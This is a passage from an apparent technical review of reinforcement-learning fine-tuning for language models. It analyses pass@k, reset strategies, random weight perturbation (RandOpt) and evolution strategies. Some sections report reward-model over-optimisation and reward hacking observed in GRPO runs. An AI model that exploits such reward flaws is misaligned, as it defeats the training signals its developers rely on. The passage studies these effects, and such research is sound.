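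The test is harder to interpret at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Part of an untrained model's success at large k may therefore be luck rather than reasoning, and a trained model that guesses less would appear to have lost an ability. The competition tests also have only 30 or 40 problems each, so one problem changes a score by about three points.

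Whether a solution counts as new also depends on the number of attempts, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability. Suppose a solution needs five steps in a row, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, and its pass@1024 is about 1%. If training on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model succeeds about 3% of the time and its pass@1024 is almost 100%. No update reinforced the full solution, and the model could already produce each step. Calling the solution new is partly a matter of definition, but the model can now solve a problem that it couldn't solve in practice before.

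In 2026, Hu and colleagues still described the question of generalisation as open. They measured only first-attempt accuracy, so their results can't settle the dispute over pass@k, though the contrast between OLMo and the other two models suggests that the answer depends on the pretrained model. The comparison between GRPO and its risk-sensitive version is the most informative because both used the same checker, prompts and starting models. On three models, changing the objective turned a loss at large k into a gain. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the risk-sensitive version improved on GRPO but still fell short of the untrained model at large k. Changing the objective can therefore prevent the loss even with a fixed checker, but it doesn't always do so.

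## Restart experiments: returning to the base model, averaging, and moving the reference

When a run stalls or gets worse, researchers often try a "reset", a word they use for three different operations. A *weight reset* returns the policy's weights to an earlier checkpoint, often the one from which reinforcement learning began. A *reference reset* makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty without changing the weights. An *optimiser reset* clears the running averages the optimiser has computed from past gradients.

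| Operation | Keeps | Discards | Immediate effect on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight reset | The reward, the prompts and any data gathered so far | Everything the policy has learned since the checkpoint | The old policy's answers return |
| Reference reset | The weights, and so the policy's behaviour | The pull towards the old reference | None |
| Optimiser reset | The weights and the reference | The recent direction and usual size of each weight's gradient | None, but the next steps differ |

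Most training runs use the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW. For every weight, Adam keeps an average of recent gradients and an average of their squares, and each step is the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. With common settings, the first average covers about the last 10 steps and the second about the last 1,000. The first step after a reset moves every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. If the gradients were pure noise, a typical step in an ongoing run would be about a quarter of that size. Resetting the optimiser therefore perturbs the weights slightly, unless the learning rate starts low and rises gradually.

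The optimiser's averages may help little in reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, found that in reinforcement learning AdamW was matched or outperformed by plain stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser that does badly in supervised training of large transformers. The pretraining experiments in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reset the optimiser but not the weights, every 200 to 1,000 steps, to counter rounding that stops the averages from updating. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes loading a checkpoint without its optimiser averages as common practice, so a weight reset often resets the optimiser too.

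A run that improves after a reset may have escaped a poor region, or the reset may only have removed a constraint on its movement. Suppose a policy stops changing because the pull toward the reference exactly balances the pull toward higher reward. Resetting the reference to the current policy removes the pull toward the reference, so the policy continues in its earlier direction. Weakening the penalty should have much the same effect. Escape is a stronger claim because it requires that the old run would have stayed poor even with more training and a weaker penalty.

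### Starting each round from a different policy

The most careful comparison of starting points comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and "iterated" means that the reward model is retrained as well.) Their policy had 410 million parameters and their proxies had 70 million or 160 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. Each of the four rounds went like this:

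1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model chose the better answer in each pair.
3. A new proxy, always starting from the same checkpoint, learned from these comparisons.
4. The policy trained against the new proxy for 6,000 PPO steps.

Wolf and colleagues scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

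The first experiments varied the proxy's training data while restarting the policy from its supervised checkpoint (the model before any reinforcement learning) in every round. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats from the starting policy. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances, whichever comparisons the proxy was trained on. The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

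Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A single round provides only 1,000, and four rounds together provide 4,000. But the amount of data can't explain the whole improvement, because proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also beat the first one. Those comparisons covered the kind of answers an optimised policy writes, which were missing from the first proxy's training data.

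Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the proxies from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With the 70-million-parameter proxies, none of these methods clearly improved on the latest proxy alone. With the larger proxies, by the fourth round, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results from joined data.

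They then compared three starting points for the policy.

| Start of each round | What the policy carries over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | Nothing | Most robust, with the best gold score at a given KL divergence |
| Last policy | Everything | Over-optimised again in round two and did not recover |
| Point between the last round's start and end | Part of each round's change | Improved steadily on average, but did not rescue the worst seeds |

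The average gold score of the continued runs did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Restarted runs that chose their comparisons in the same way improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued runs' failure to falling entropy, which would mean that these runs lost coverage rather than reached a local optimum. This is plausible but untested, since no run restored the entropy while keeping the weights.

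The KL penalty can't have contributed much to these differences. Its strength was 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its reference lost 0.02 points of reward. On a proxy's scale, that is the difference between a 50% and a 50.5% chance that people prefer an answer. The comparison is therefore almost purely between starting weights.

### What carries over to a fixed reward

The reward model changed every round, so the success of the restarts is weak evidence about a fixed reward. Each restarted round began from the same weights and used the same settings, so any improvement beyond random variation between seeds came from the new reward model. With a fixed reward model, the fourth restart would repeat the first run with a different seed, and its gold score would probably fall below zero past 200 nats again.

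The failure of the continued runs applies better to a fixed reward. These runs failed to recover even though each round brought a new proxy, which should have lowered the scores of their bad habits. A fixed proxy would have kept rewarding those habits, so recovery should be even harder. However, each continued run trained its next proxy on answers from its own damaged policy, so worse proxies may have caused some of the trouble.

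Every round also lasted 6,000 steps, whether or not the gold score had already peaked, so a continued run started from a policy that was past its peak. Gao and colleagues predict that in staged training, a fresh reward model at each stage adds to the total gain, but they assume that every stage still makes progress. The experiment did not test what would happen if each round stopped near its peak and the next continued from there. Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping when training doesn't restart from the supervised checkpoint.

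With restarts, the policy has to relearn the same things in every round, and it can't build on anything that took more than 6,000 steps to learn. Wolf and colleagues describe this as a limit on what restarts can gain, and they suspect that interpolation might catch up after more rounds.

### Going part of the way back

Interpolation sets each weight at the start of round k to

start(k) = (1 − η) · start(k−1) + η · end(k−1),

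where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1 this is ordinary continuation, and with η = 0 every round starts from the supervised checkpoint. Wolf and colleagues took the formula from *WARP* (2024), in which Ramé and colleagues propose averaging the weights of policies trained on a reward. The idea goes back to WiSE-FT, a technique for making fine-tuned models more robust.

For small changes, moving the weights halfway back leaves about a quarter of the KL divergence, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance in weight space. On the over-optimisation curve with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, a policy at 16 nats has gained 0.8 points of true reward. Moving it halfway back, to 4 nats, raises the gain to 1.2. A policy that stopped at 1 nat has also gained 0.8, but moving it halfway back reduces the gain to 0.45. Interpolation therefore helps a policy that went too far but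 harms one that stopped too soon. It works like early stopping applied after training, provided that performance doesn't dip along the straight line between the two models.

Expanding the formula over several rounds suggests why the worst seeds did not recover. Each new start equals the supervised checkpoint plus η times the sum of all weight changes from earlier rounds. With η = 0.5, half of a harmful change from round one remains at the start of round four unless later training has reversed it. Later interpolations don't reduce it further, because each one goes back only toward the start of the previous round, not toward the supervised checkpoint.

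Interpolation did better with the larger proxies. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a more accurate proxy gives better directions for recovery and also causes less over-optimisation in the first place. The second effect would make interpolation look better even if it produced no escape, because there would be less over-optimisation to recover from.

Elastic Reset, a 2023 method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, also returns the policy only part of the way to the initial model. It keeps a running average of the policy's weights during training. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and restarts the average from the initial model. Each new average therefore contains a share of the initial weights, so each reset moves the policy back toward them.

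Suppose four separate runs each change the weights by a part that all runs share plus an independent part of the same length. Averaging the runs keeps the shared part whole and halves the independent part. If only one run has found an exploit, averaging cuts that exploit's contribution to the weight change to a quarter, but an exploit that all four have found survives intact. Reruns against a fixed proxy start from the same checkpoint and are exposed to the same errors in the proxy, so they could plausibly find the same exploits.

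### Moving the reference

A reference reset leaves the policy where it is. If every stage of training converges, each one multiplies the answers' probabilities by exp(r/β) again, where β is the strength of the penalty. If two answers start equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.5 and β is 0.3, the better answer has a probability of 84% after the first stage, 97% after the second and 99.3% after the third. A single stage with β = 0.1 also ends at 99.3%. (*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats reference resets together with the collapse of coverage.)

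If resets did only this, a weaker penalty would work just as well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries, trained the reward model on these labels, and then kept it fixed. They moved the policy's reference every 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary.

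| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets added 8 to 16 points in three cases and made no real difference in the fourth, where the fixed reference already gave 82.5%. With DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from preference pairs without a reward model, resets changed the results by only −1.4 to +1.8 points. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that resets help a policy avoid sharp peaks in a reward model's scores, in which case DPO would not benefit from them.

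Two controls on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model test the weaker-penalty explanation. One kept the original reference and used constant penalties with β between 0.03 and 0.08, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 in the runs with resets. A run of 1,500 steps with β = 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps ends in its eighth stage, so the formula gives an equivalent constant penalty of 0.3/8, or about 0.04, which is within the tested range. But none of the constant penalties matched the gold scores of the runs with resets.

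The other control also kept the original reference but weakened the penalty on a schedule, dividing β by two when the second stage would have begun, by three when the third would have begun, and so on. This did clearly better than a constant penalty but worse than the resets, so greater freedom to move explains only part of the resets' gain.

Ackermann and colleagues think that a moving reference keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, while a weaker penalty towards the original model does not. They also argue that continuing each stage after the reward levels off brings the policy to a flatter region where the proxy is more accurate. In runs of 1,500 steps, resetting less often generally worked better, even though a reset every 400 steps allows only three resets instead of seven. This result fits their explanation, but frequent resets also let the policy drift further from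 its start, which could itself do harm.

Incomplete convergence is another possible explanation. Resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty only if every stage converges, and stages of 200 steps may well not. Before convergence, a pull towards the current policy and a weak pull towards the original one lead to different policies, whether or not flatness plays a role. The controls also covered only one model and one task.

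In the instruction-following experiments described earlier, resets had no consistent advantage over a KL penalty with a fixed reference. They changed the win rate by +0.5, −0.5 and −3.6 percentage points for policies of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. There may have been too few resets, since the runs lasted only 500 or 1,000 steps, which allows two to four resets at the usual interval of 200 steps.

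The summarisation results are good evidence that resets can improve a run against a fixed proxy. They don't show that resets can free a stuck policy, because the policies started from a sensible supervised model and there was no sign that they were stuck. The resets seem to have improved the path that training took.

A reference can also adapt continuously instead of at intervals. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), the reference model makes minimal corrections to the policy's answers, and the corrected answers serve as the constraint. The constraint tightens when the answers get worse and relaxes when they improve. The paper reports substantially higher rewards on dialogue and code, with stable training.

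### Resets in very long runs

Resets of the reference became better known through *ProRL* (2025), which, as discussed earlier, claimed that a long reasoning run widened the range of problems the model could solve. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the ProRL team moved the reference when the reward stagnated, because by then the KL penalty was overwhelming the reward. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same NVIDIA team, gives a run-by-run account of training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. What the team called a hard reset replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's averages.

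| Run | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, with mathematics, code, science and puzzles | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores improved again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following tasks | Answers suddenly grew longer as the model repeated itself and failed to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for answers that did not end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off |
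| 6 and 7 | 32 answers per prompt instead of 16, and two hard resets | Scores improved again |
| 8 | Twice the maximum length, and 16 answers per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on code and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the original model had put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets and so failed even easy arithmetic.

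These results show that training can continue for a very long time with resets, but most of them don't establish that the resets were the reason. In runs 6 and 7, the team also doubled the number of answers per prompt. With more answers per group, GRPO gets mixed results on harder problems, which could restart progress without a reset. Earlier runs changed the reward itself by adding new tasks and a length penalty.

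Run 2 is the exception, because it used the same settings as run 1. When the team extended run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, dropped sharply. This comparison is the best evidence in the account. It looks more like an escape than anything in the summarisation experiments, because the original run was getting worse. But it seems to be a single pair of runs, and a sudden collapse may depend on the random seed.

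It also leaves the cause unclear, since the reset replaced the reference and cleared the optimiser at the same time. The team's explanation is that the KL term comes to dominate training. But the penalty's strength was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 100 nats would subtract only 0.01 points, compared with a full point for a correct answer in mathematics. Unless the divergence was enormous or the estimate of it very noisy, the old reference can't have restricted the policy much. Clearing the optimiser could be the cause instead, although the results with plain gradient descent suggest that the optimiser's averages matter little in reinforcement learning.

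The timing of the resets adds a bias, because the team intervened when validation scores fell or levelled off, and scores tend to recover after an unusually low reading. If a score varies randomly around a stable average and someone resets the run whenever a reading is two points below that average, the next reading will be two points higher on average even if the reset does nothing. The validation set also included problems from the benchmarks in the final evaluation, so using it to choose when to intervene may have raised the final scores slightly.

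### Retraining a prover when progress stops

Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, used a weight reset while training against a fixed checker. Their system, BFS-Prover-V2, writes mathematical proofs one step at a time in Lean, a programming language whose compiler verifies every step. It learns by expert iteration. In each round, the current model runs about ten million proof searches over some three million problems, then trains on the steps from the successful searches. The team leaves out steps that were very predictable to the model, because it would learn little from them, and very surprising ones, because they were often needlessly complicated.

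Progress still levels off after several rounds. Xin and colleagues think that the model settles into a proving style and stops finding other approaches. When this happens, they do the following:

1. The current model solves all the earlier problems again, often with shorter and more direct proofs.
2. A stricter filter discards a much larger share of the steps.
3. A fresh copy of the general pretrained model trains on what remains, and the rounds continue from there.

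Xin and colleagues train a new model on the old model's best proofs without reusing the old weights, a method they call a soft reset. Scores on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, dropped after each retraining, then recovered and passed the previous peak. The 7-billion-parameter version eventually solved 82.4% of the test problems, compared with 73.0% for the team's previous system of the same size.

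Of all these experiments, this is the best candidate for an escape from a plateau with a fixed reward. The old model had levelled off, and the retrained model reached a higher score with the same checker. A compiler is also hard to reward-hack, so the improvement is very likely real.

The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the retrained model also had cleaner data, three passes over that data instead of one, and a learning rate that started four times as high. Isolating the effect of the fresh weights would require training the old model on the new data with the same settings. If it improved just as much, better data would explain the whole gain. Xin and colleagues also retrained from the base model when a round produced very large amounts of new data, so not every retraining was a response to a plateau.

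They describe the plateau as a local optimum in the space of weights. The temporary drop in the scores shows only that the fresh model had not yet caught up. That model started from the pretrained checkpoint, so it never crossed a valley between two peaks. Applying the straight-line test between the old weights and the new ones would be more informative.

*Echo Chamber* also restarted expert iteration from the pretrained model in every round, but without such gains. The prover's team restarted much less often, and only after a strong model had rewritten the training data.

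### A controlled comparison

One experiment can separate the effects of the three resets by training all eight on/off combinations against the same fixed proxy for the same number of steps. In Wolf and colleagues' setup, four rounds took about 35 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and scoring with the gold model took another 18. At that rate, eight seeds for each combination would need about 3,400 processor-hours. The single sequence of runs in *Scaling Up RL* took about 16,000, on faster processors. A ninth group with no resets and a gradually weaker penalty would show how much of any improvement comes from letting the model move further from the reference.

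## Random perturbation of weights: how dense are better models?

The most direct way to find out how well a model's neighbors in weight space perform is to add random noise to its weights and score the result. The researcher draws one random number per weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, adds these numbers to the weights, and tests the changed model on a set of problems. The changed model isn't trained further, so the trial needs no gradient and its result doesn't depend on how well a training algorithm works. The changed models usually answer by greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token), so differences in score come from the weights rather than random sampling.

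### Solution density

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define a model's *solution density* as the probability that a random perturbation raises its score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ stands for the weights, ε for the noise and s for the score. If 20 of 1,000 perturbed models beat the original by five points or more, the estimated density at that margin is 2%.

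Gan and Isola made 1,000 perturbations of each of several Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with σ = 0.005. They scored each one on GSM8K, olympiad problems and Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Density rose with model size at every margin they plotted. In a count with 500 perturbations, the share that matched or beat the original model rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

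Most of the better models were specialists. Gan and Isola ranked 500 perturbations on seven tasks, including programming and chemistry, and calculated one minus the average correlation between the rankings. This number is 0 if the perturbations rank in the same order on every task and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It rose with model size, so a perturbation that helped a large model with mathematics often made it worse at something else.

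A high density is less surprising than it sounds. Wherever a smooth score has any slope, a tiny random change is as likely to go up as down, so the density at zero margin approaches 50% as σ shrinks. Larger noise also runs into curvature. If g is the length of the gradient and c the total downward curvature over all directions, the score changes by about

σ·g·z − σ²·c/2,

where z is a standard normal number. The perturbation helps if z exceeds σ·c/(2g). The density is 16% when this threshold is 1 and 2.3% when it is 2. Since the threshold is proportional to σ, halving the noise can raise the density from 2.3% to 16%.

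A density of zero in a small model may therefore mean only that noise of that size breaks it. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used noise about a seventeenth as large (σ = 0.0003) and found improvements on three tasks for every Qwen2.5 model it tested, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At least part of the trend with size is probably due to larger models tolerating more noise. Densities above 50% need another explanation. Ties may account for some of the excess, because the count includes perturbations that only matched the original. Gan and Isola's explanation is that a large pretrained model lies in a valley of the accuracy landscape for each task, so changes in many directions improve accuracy.

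A small test set can also make perturbations look better by luck. Suppose a perturbation changes whether the model's answer is correct on 20% of 200 problems, with each change equally likely to be for better or worse. About 7% of such perturbations would show a gain of five percentage points or more by chance.

### What a given density costs

With a density of 1%, about 300 guesses give a 95% chance of at least one improvement. The arithmetic is the same as for restarts, but here the independence assumption holds, because each guess is a separate draw around the same model. The table assumes 200 problems per guess.

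| Density | Guesses for a 95% chance | Answers to score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 59,800 |
| 10% | 29 | 5,800 |
| 50% | 5 | 1,000 |

For comparison, a GRPO round with 128 prompts and eight answers to each also scores about 1,000 answers, then computes a gradient. Random guessing is competitive at densities of 10% or more, at least for finding a first improvement. It requires a lot of compute well before the density falls to one in a million.

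The searcher must also distinguish a real improvement from luck. In the example with 200 problems, the luckiest of 5,000 models that are all as good as the original would appear more than 11 points better than it, so the searcher needs to test any winner on fresh problems.

### Three regimes in a small model

To see where a dense neighbourhood comes from, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves, predicting each value from the ones before it. They then perturbed it 1,000 times and checked how well the changed networks continued a straight line. The outcome depended on the pretraining:

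- **Needle in a haystack.** With no pretraining, none of the perturbed networks continued the line well. Good solutions were too far away for random guessing.
- **Thicket.** After pretraining on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, different perturbations continued the same curve in different ways, and some of them followed the line closely.
- **Plateau.** After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, so no perturbation could help. (Here "plateau" means the top of the landscape, whereas a stalled run on a plateau still has better policies to find.)

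Variety in the pretraining data therefore seems to matter in this small model. Gan and Isola leave open whether it is also decisive in language models. Their language-model results also suggest that pretraining is needed, since guessing around random weights scored close to zero at every model size, and guessing around a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters brought no improvement.

### RandOpt: guess, select, vote

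Gan and Isola turned the measurement into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Draw 5,000 random seeds. Each seed generates one noise vector, with σ set to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Add each vector to the original weights and score the resulting model on the same 200 training problems.
3. Keep the 50 best seeds.
4. For a new question, let all 50 models answer and return the most common answer.

The guesses don't depend on each other, so they can all run at once. On a cluster of 200 GH200 processors, a smaller version with 2,000 guesses took 3.2 minutes.

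The table shows accuracy in percent for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, whose training data are public. Evolution strategies (ES) also perturb the weights but update them step by step.

| Task | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt (50 votes) | ES (50 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| MATH-500 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 62.0 |
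| OlympiadBench | 28.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 35.4 | 44.7 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Ordering stories (ROCStories) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Classifying reactions (USPTO) | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 46.3 |

On five of the seven tasks, RandOpt beat every method that gave a single answer. But it used 50 times as much computation per question, and ES did better than RandOpt on four tasks when ES also had 50 votes. According to Gan and Isola, voting also brought PPO and GRPO to about 79% on Countdown.

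They describe the training compute as equal for all methods, but their formula and settings give the same figure only for RandOpt and ES. PPO comes to about half that figure, and GRPO to either 0.8 or 6.6 times it, depending on whether its batch size of 1,024 counts answers or problems. The comparison is good enough to show that guessing is a serious competitor, but small differences between the methods mean little.

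Much of RandOpt's gain on GSM8K came from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer after four hash signs, and a strict checker rejected correct answers that lacked them. Gan and Isola broke down the gain for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which reached 86.7% with RandOpt. Format repairs added 19.0 percentage points and newly correct answers added 12.3, while errors on problems the original model had solved subtracted 0.7. The original model had therefore already worked out about 60% of the newly accepted answers. Formatting also explained a large part of GRPO's gain.

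### Better weights or more votes?

In an independent replication, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) question whether the improvement has much to do with weights. They ran the published code on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and came within 3.7 points of the reported accuracy on six tasks, and 6.8 points above it on Countdown. When they perturbed less and less of the model, noise in a single component of the first layer still recovered at least 85% of the gain on Countdown.

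Finally, they left the weights unchanged and added a random number to the model's raw output for each token in the vocabulary, just before the softmax step. Each ensemble member used its own fixed set of numbers at every position and for every question, which gave it a constant bias toward some tokens and against others. Selection and voting worked as in RandOpt.

| Task | Before | RandOpt | Random word preferences | Vote on ordinary samples | Average of the winners' weights |
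|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 | 87.6 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 62.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 66.1 |

Random word preferences did about as well as random weight perturbations, although the search tried only 1,000 preferences and RandOpt tried 5,000 perturbations. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of guesses, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task pairs, and each was better on three of the other six.

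Ordinary voting among sampled answers explains most of the gain on this model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of twenty wrong answers 3% of the time. In 50 samples, the correct answer appears about 20 times and a typical wrong one once or twice, so voting raises accuracy on that question from 40% to nearly 100% without a better model.

Gan and Isola had found that voting on ordinary samples scored 66.8% on Countdown, compared with 92.1% here with the same model. Dufour and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 for every task. The 25-point gap suggests that the earlier baseline used poor settings.

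Selection matters more for weaker models, whose ordinary samples are often wrong. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, voting reached 34.3% at the best temperature, and RandOpt reached 37.4%.

The last column of the table is the most informative about the landscape. Averaging the winners' weights produced a single model that was hardly better than the original. If all the winners had shared a strong common direction, averaging would have kept it and cancelled much of the rest.

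Dufour and colleagues leave open the possibility of useful structure near the pretrained weights, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters. Their criticism applies more to RandOpt than to the density measurements. They argue that small noise in the weights mainly shifts the outputs in proportion to the noise. This approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changed token choices at σ = 0.001, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, where the approximation fails for most of the changed tokens.

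### Distilling the winners and searching again

A single model with a higher score is better evidence that a better point exists than an ensemble's vote is. Gan and Isola produced such a model by distilling the ensemble. The 50 winning models generated 25,000 solutions to 500 training problems, and the original model was trained on the solutions to the harder problems. Distillation raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on GSM8K from 58.8% to 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the full ensemble. The 3-billion-parameter model rose from 79.8% to 84.3%, compared with 87.1% for its ensemble. Distillation added about 2% to the training compute.

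A new search can then start from the distilled model. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt*, a July 2026 blog post by Gan and Isola, describes repeatedly perturbing the current model, selecting the best versions, and distilling them into one model. After four rounds on GSM8K, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct scored 92.87% as a single model, while ES with the same compute levelled off just below 89%.

The loop closely resembles expert iteration, except that it accepts or rejects whole perturbed models rather than individual answers, then trains on the solutions the accepted models write. The result suggests that a new centre can still have better models around it after several rounds. However, it comes from the method's inventors, who tested one model on one task. They also did not compare the method with a version that distils votes on the unperturbed model's own samples, which would show whether the noise in the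 weights adds anything.

### Evolution strategies

ES takes many small steps where RandOpt makes one large guess. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each round goes like this:

1. Add N separate noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_N to the current weights, giving N models. They used N = 30.
2. Score every model.
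3. Subtract the average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation, which gives z₁, …, z_N.
4. Move the weights: θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ zₙεₙ, where α is the step size.

The update moves the weights towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt. It needs no backpropagation, so it takes little more memory than running the model.

Surprisingly, 30 models are enough. For a simple slope in a space of 1.5 billion weights, the cosine between the update and the true gradient is about √(30/1,500,000,000), or 0.00014, so almost the entire step is random. But the small useful part points the same way in every round, so it adds up, while the random parts largely cancel in any given direction. ES can therefore work if the random movement does little harm.

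On Countdown, Qiu and colleagues reported higher accuracy for ES than for PPO or GRPO on all seven models they tested. They used the same settings for every ES run but tuned the penalty strength and learning rate separately for each reinforcement learning run.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, did not confirm the advantage. Using the same ES code and a different implementation of GRPO, they compared the two methods on two small models and four mathematical tasks. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by no more than about four points, but by 22 points on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B. Three groups of results are available for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown:

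| Experiment | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Gan and Isola | 27.5 | 44.2 |
| Abdi and colleagues | 56.4 | 53.0 |

GRPO's result varies by more than 40 points between teams, far more than the methods differ within any team. The baselines in the RandOpt experiments need the same caution. Gan and Isola's largest gain was on Countdown with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where RandOpt raised accuracy from 10.8% to 63.6% and GRPO scored 10.0%. Qiu and colleagues got 51.3% from GRPO on the same task with the same model.

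### Forgetting

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown and tested it during training on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling afterwards and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

By round 500, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO. GRPO left close to 95% of the weights unchanged to within a millionth, while ES changed nearly all of them. The ES update formula explains much of this difference. The random part of each step moves every weight by about α/√N, where α is the step size. In Gan and Isola's ES runs, α was 0.0005, so each round moved a weight by about 0.00009, and 500 independent steps add up to about 0.002. This is as large as the noise in a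 typical RandOpt guess.

The test covered one model and one earlier skill, and stopping at round 200 would have avoided part of the loss. Still, the test shows that directions that hardly affect one task can matter for another. A fixed reward that covers only the new task does not measure the effect on other tasks.

### Does ES exploit the reward less?

Qiu and colleagues argue that ES is less prone to reward hacking because it improves a whole distribution of models rather than a single one. ES maximizes a smoothed version of the reward, in which the value at each point is the average reward of the perturbed models around it. Smoothing removes narrow peaks. If the extra reward from an exploit fades like a bell curve of width σ, smoothing lowers its peak to 71% of its original height when it fades in one direction, and to 3% when it fades in ten.

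Like Ackermann and colleagues' preference for flat maxima, smoothing gives little protection against errors that cover a wide region.

The evidence comes from training models to give concise answers. In the ICML 2026 poster for *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, ES reached better combinations of reward and KL divergence from the original model than GRPO did, without any KL penalty. Qiu and colleagues also saw reward hacking in some of the GRPO runs. This direct observation is stronger evidence than the KL comparison, because Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. However, a reward for brevity is much simpler than a learned reward model.

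### Reward that rises, peaks and decays

Liang and colleagues suggest that 30 perturbations suffice because the fine-tuning landscape has *low-dimensional curvature*, meaning that a few steep directions determine most of the improvement and the score hardly changes along the rest. Whether a perturbation succeeds then depends on its components in the steep directions. If it had to go the right way in each of five directions, it would succeed one time in 32, whether the model had a million weights or a billion.

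Other evidence suggests that few directions matter. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) cites TinyLoRA, a method in which training from rewards needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer adjustable parameters than supervised training.

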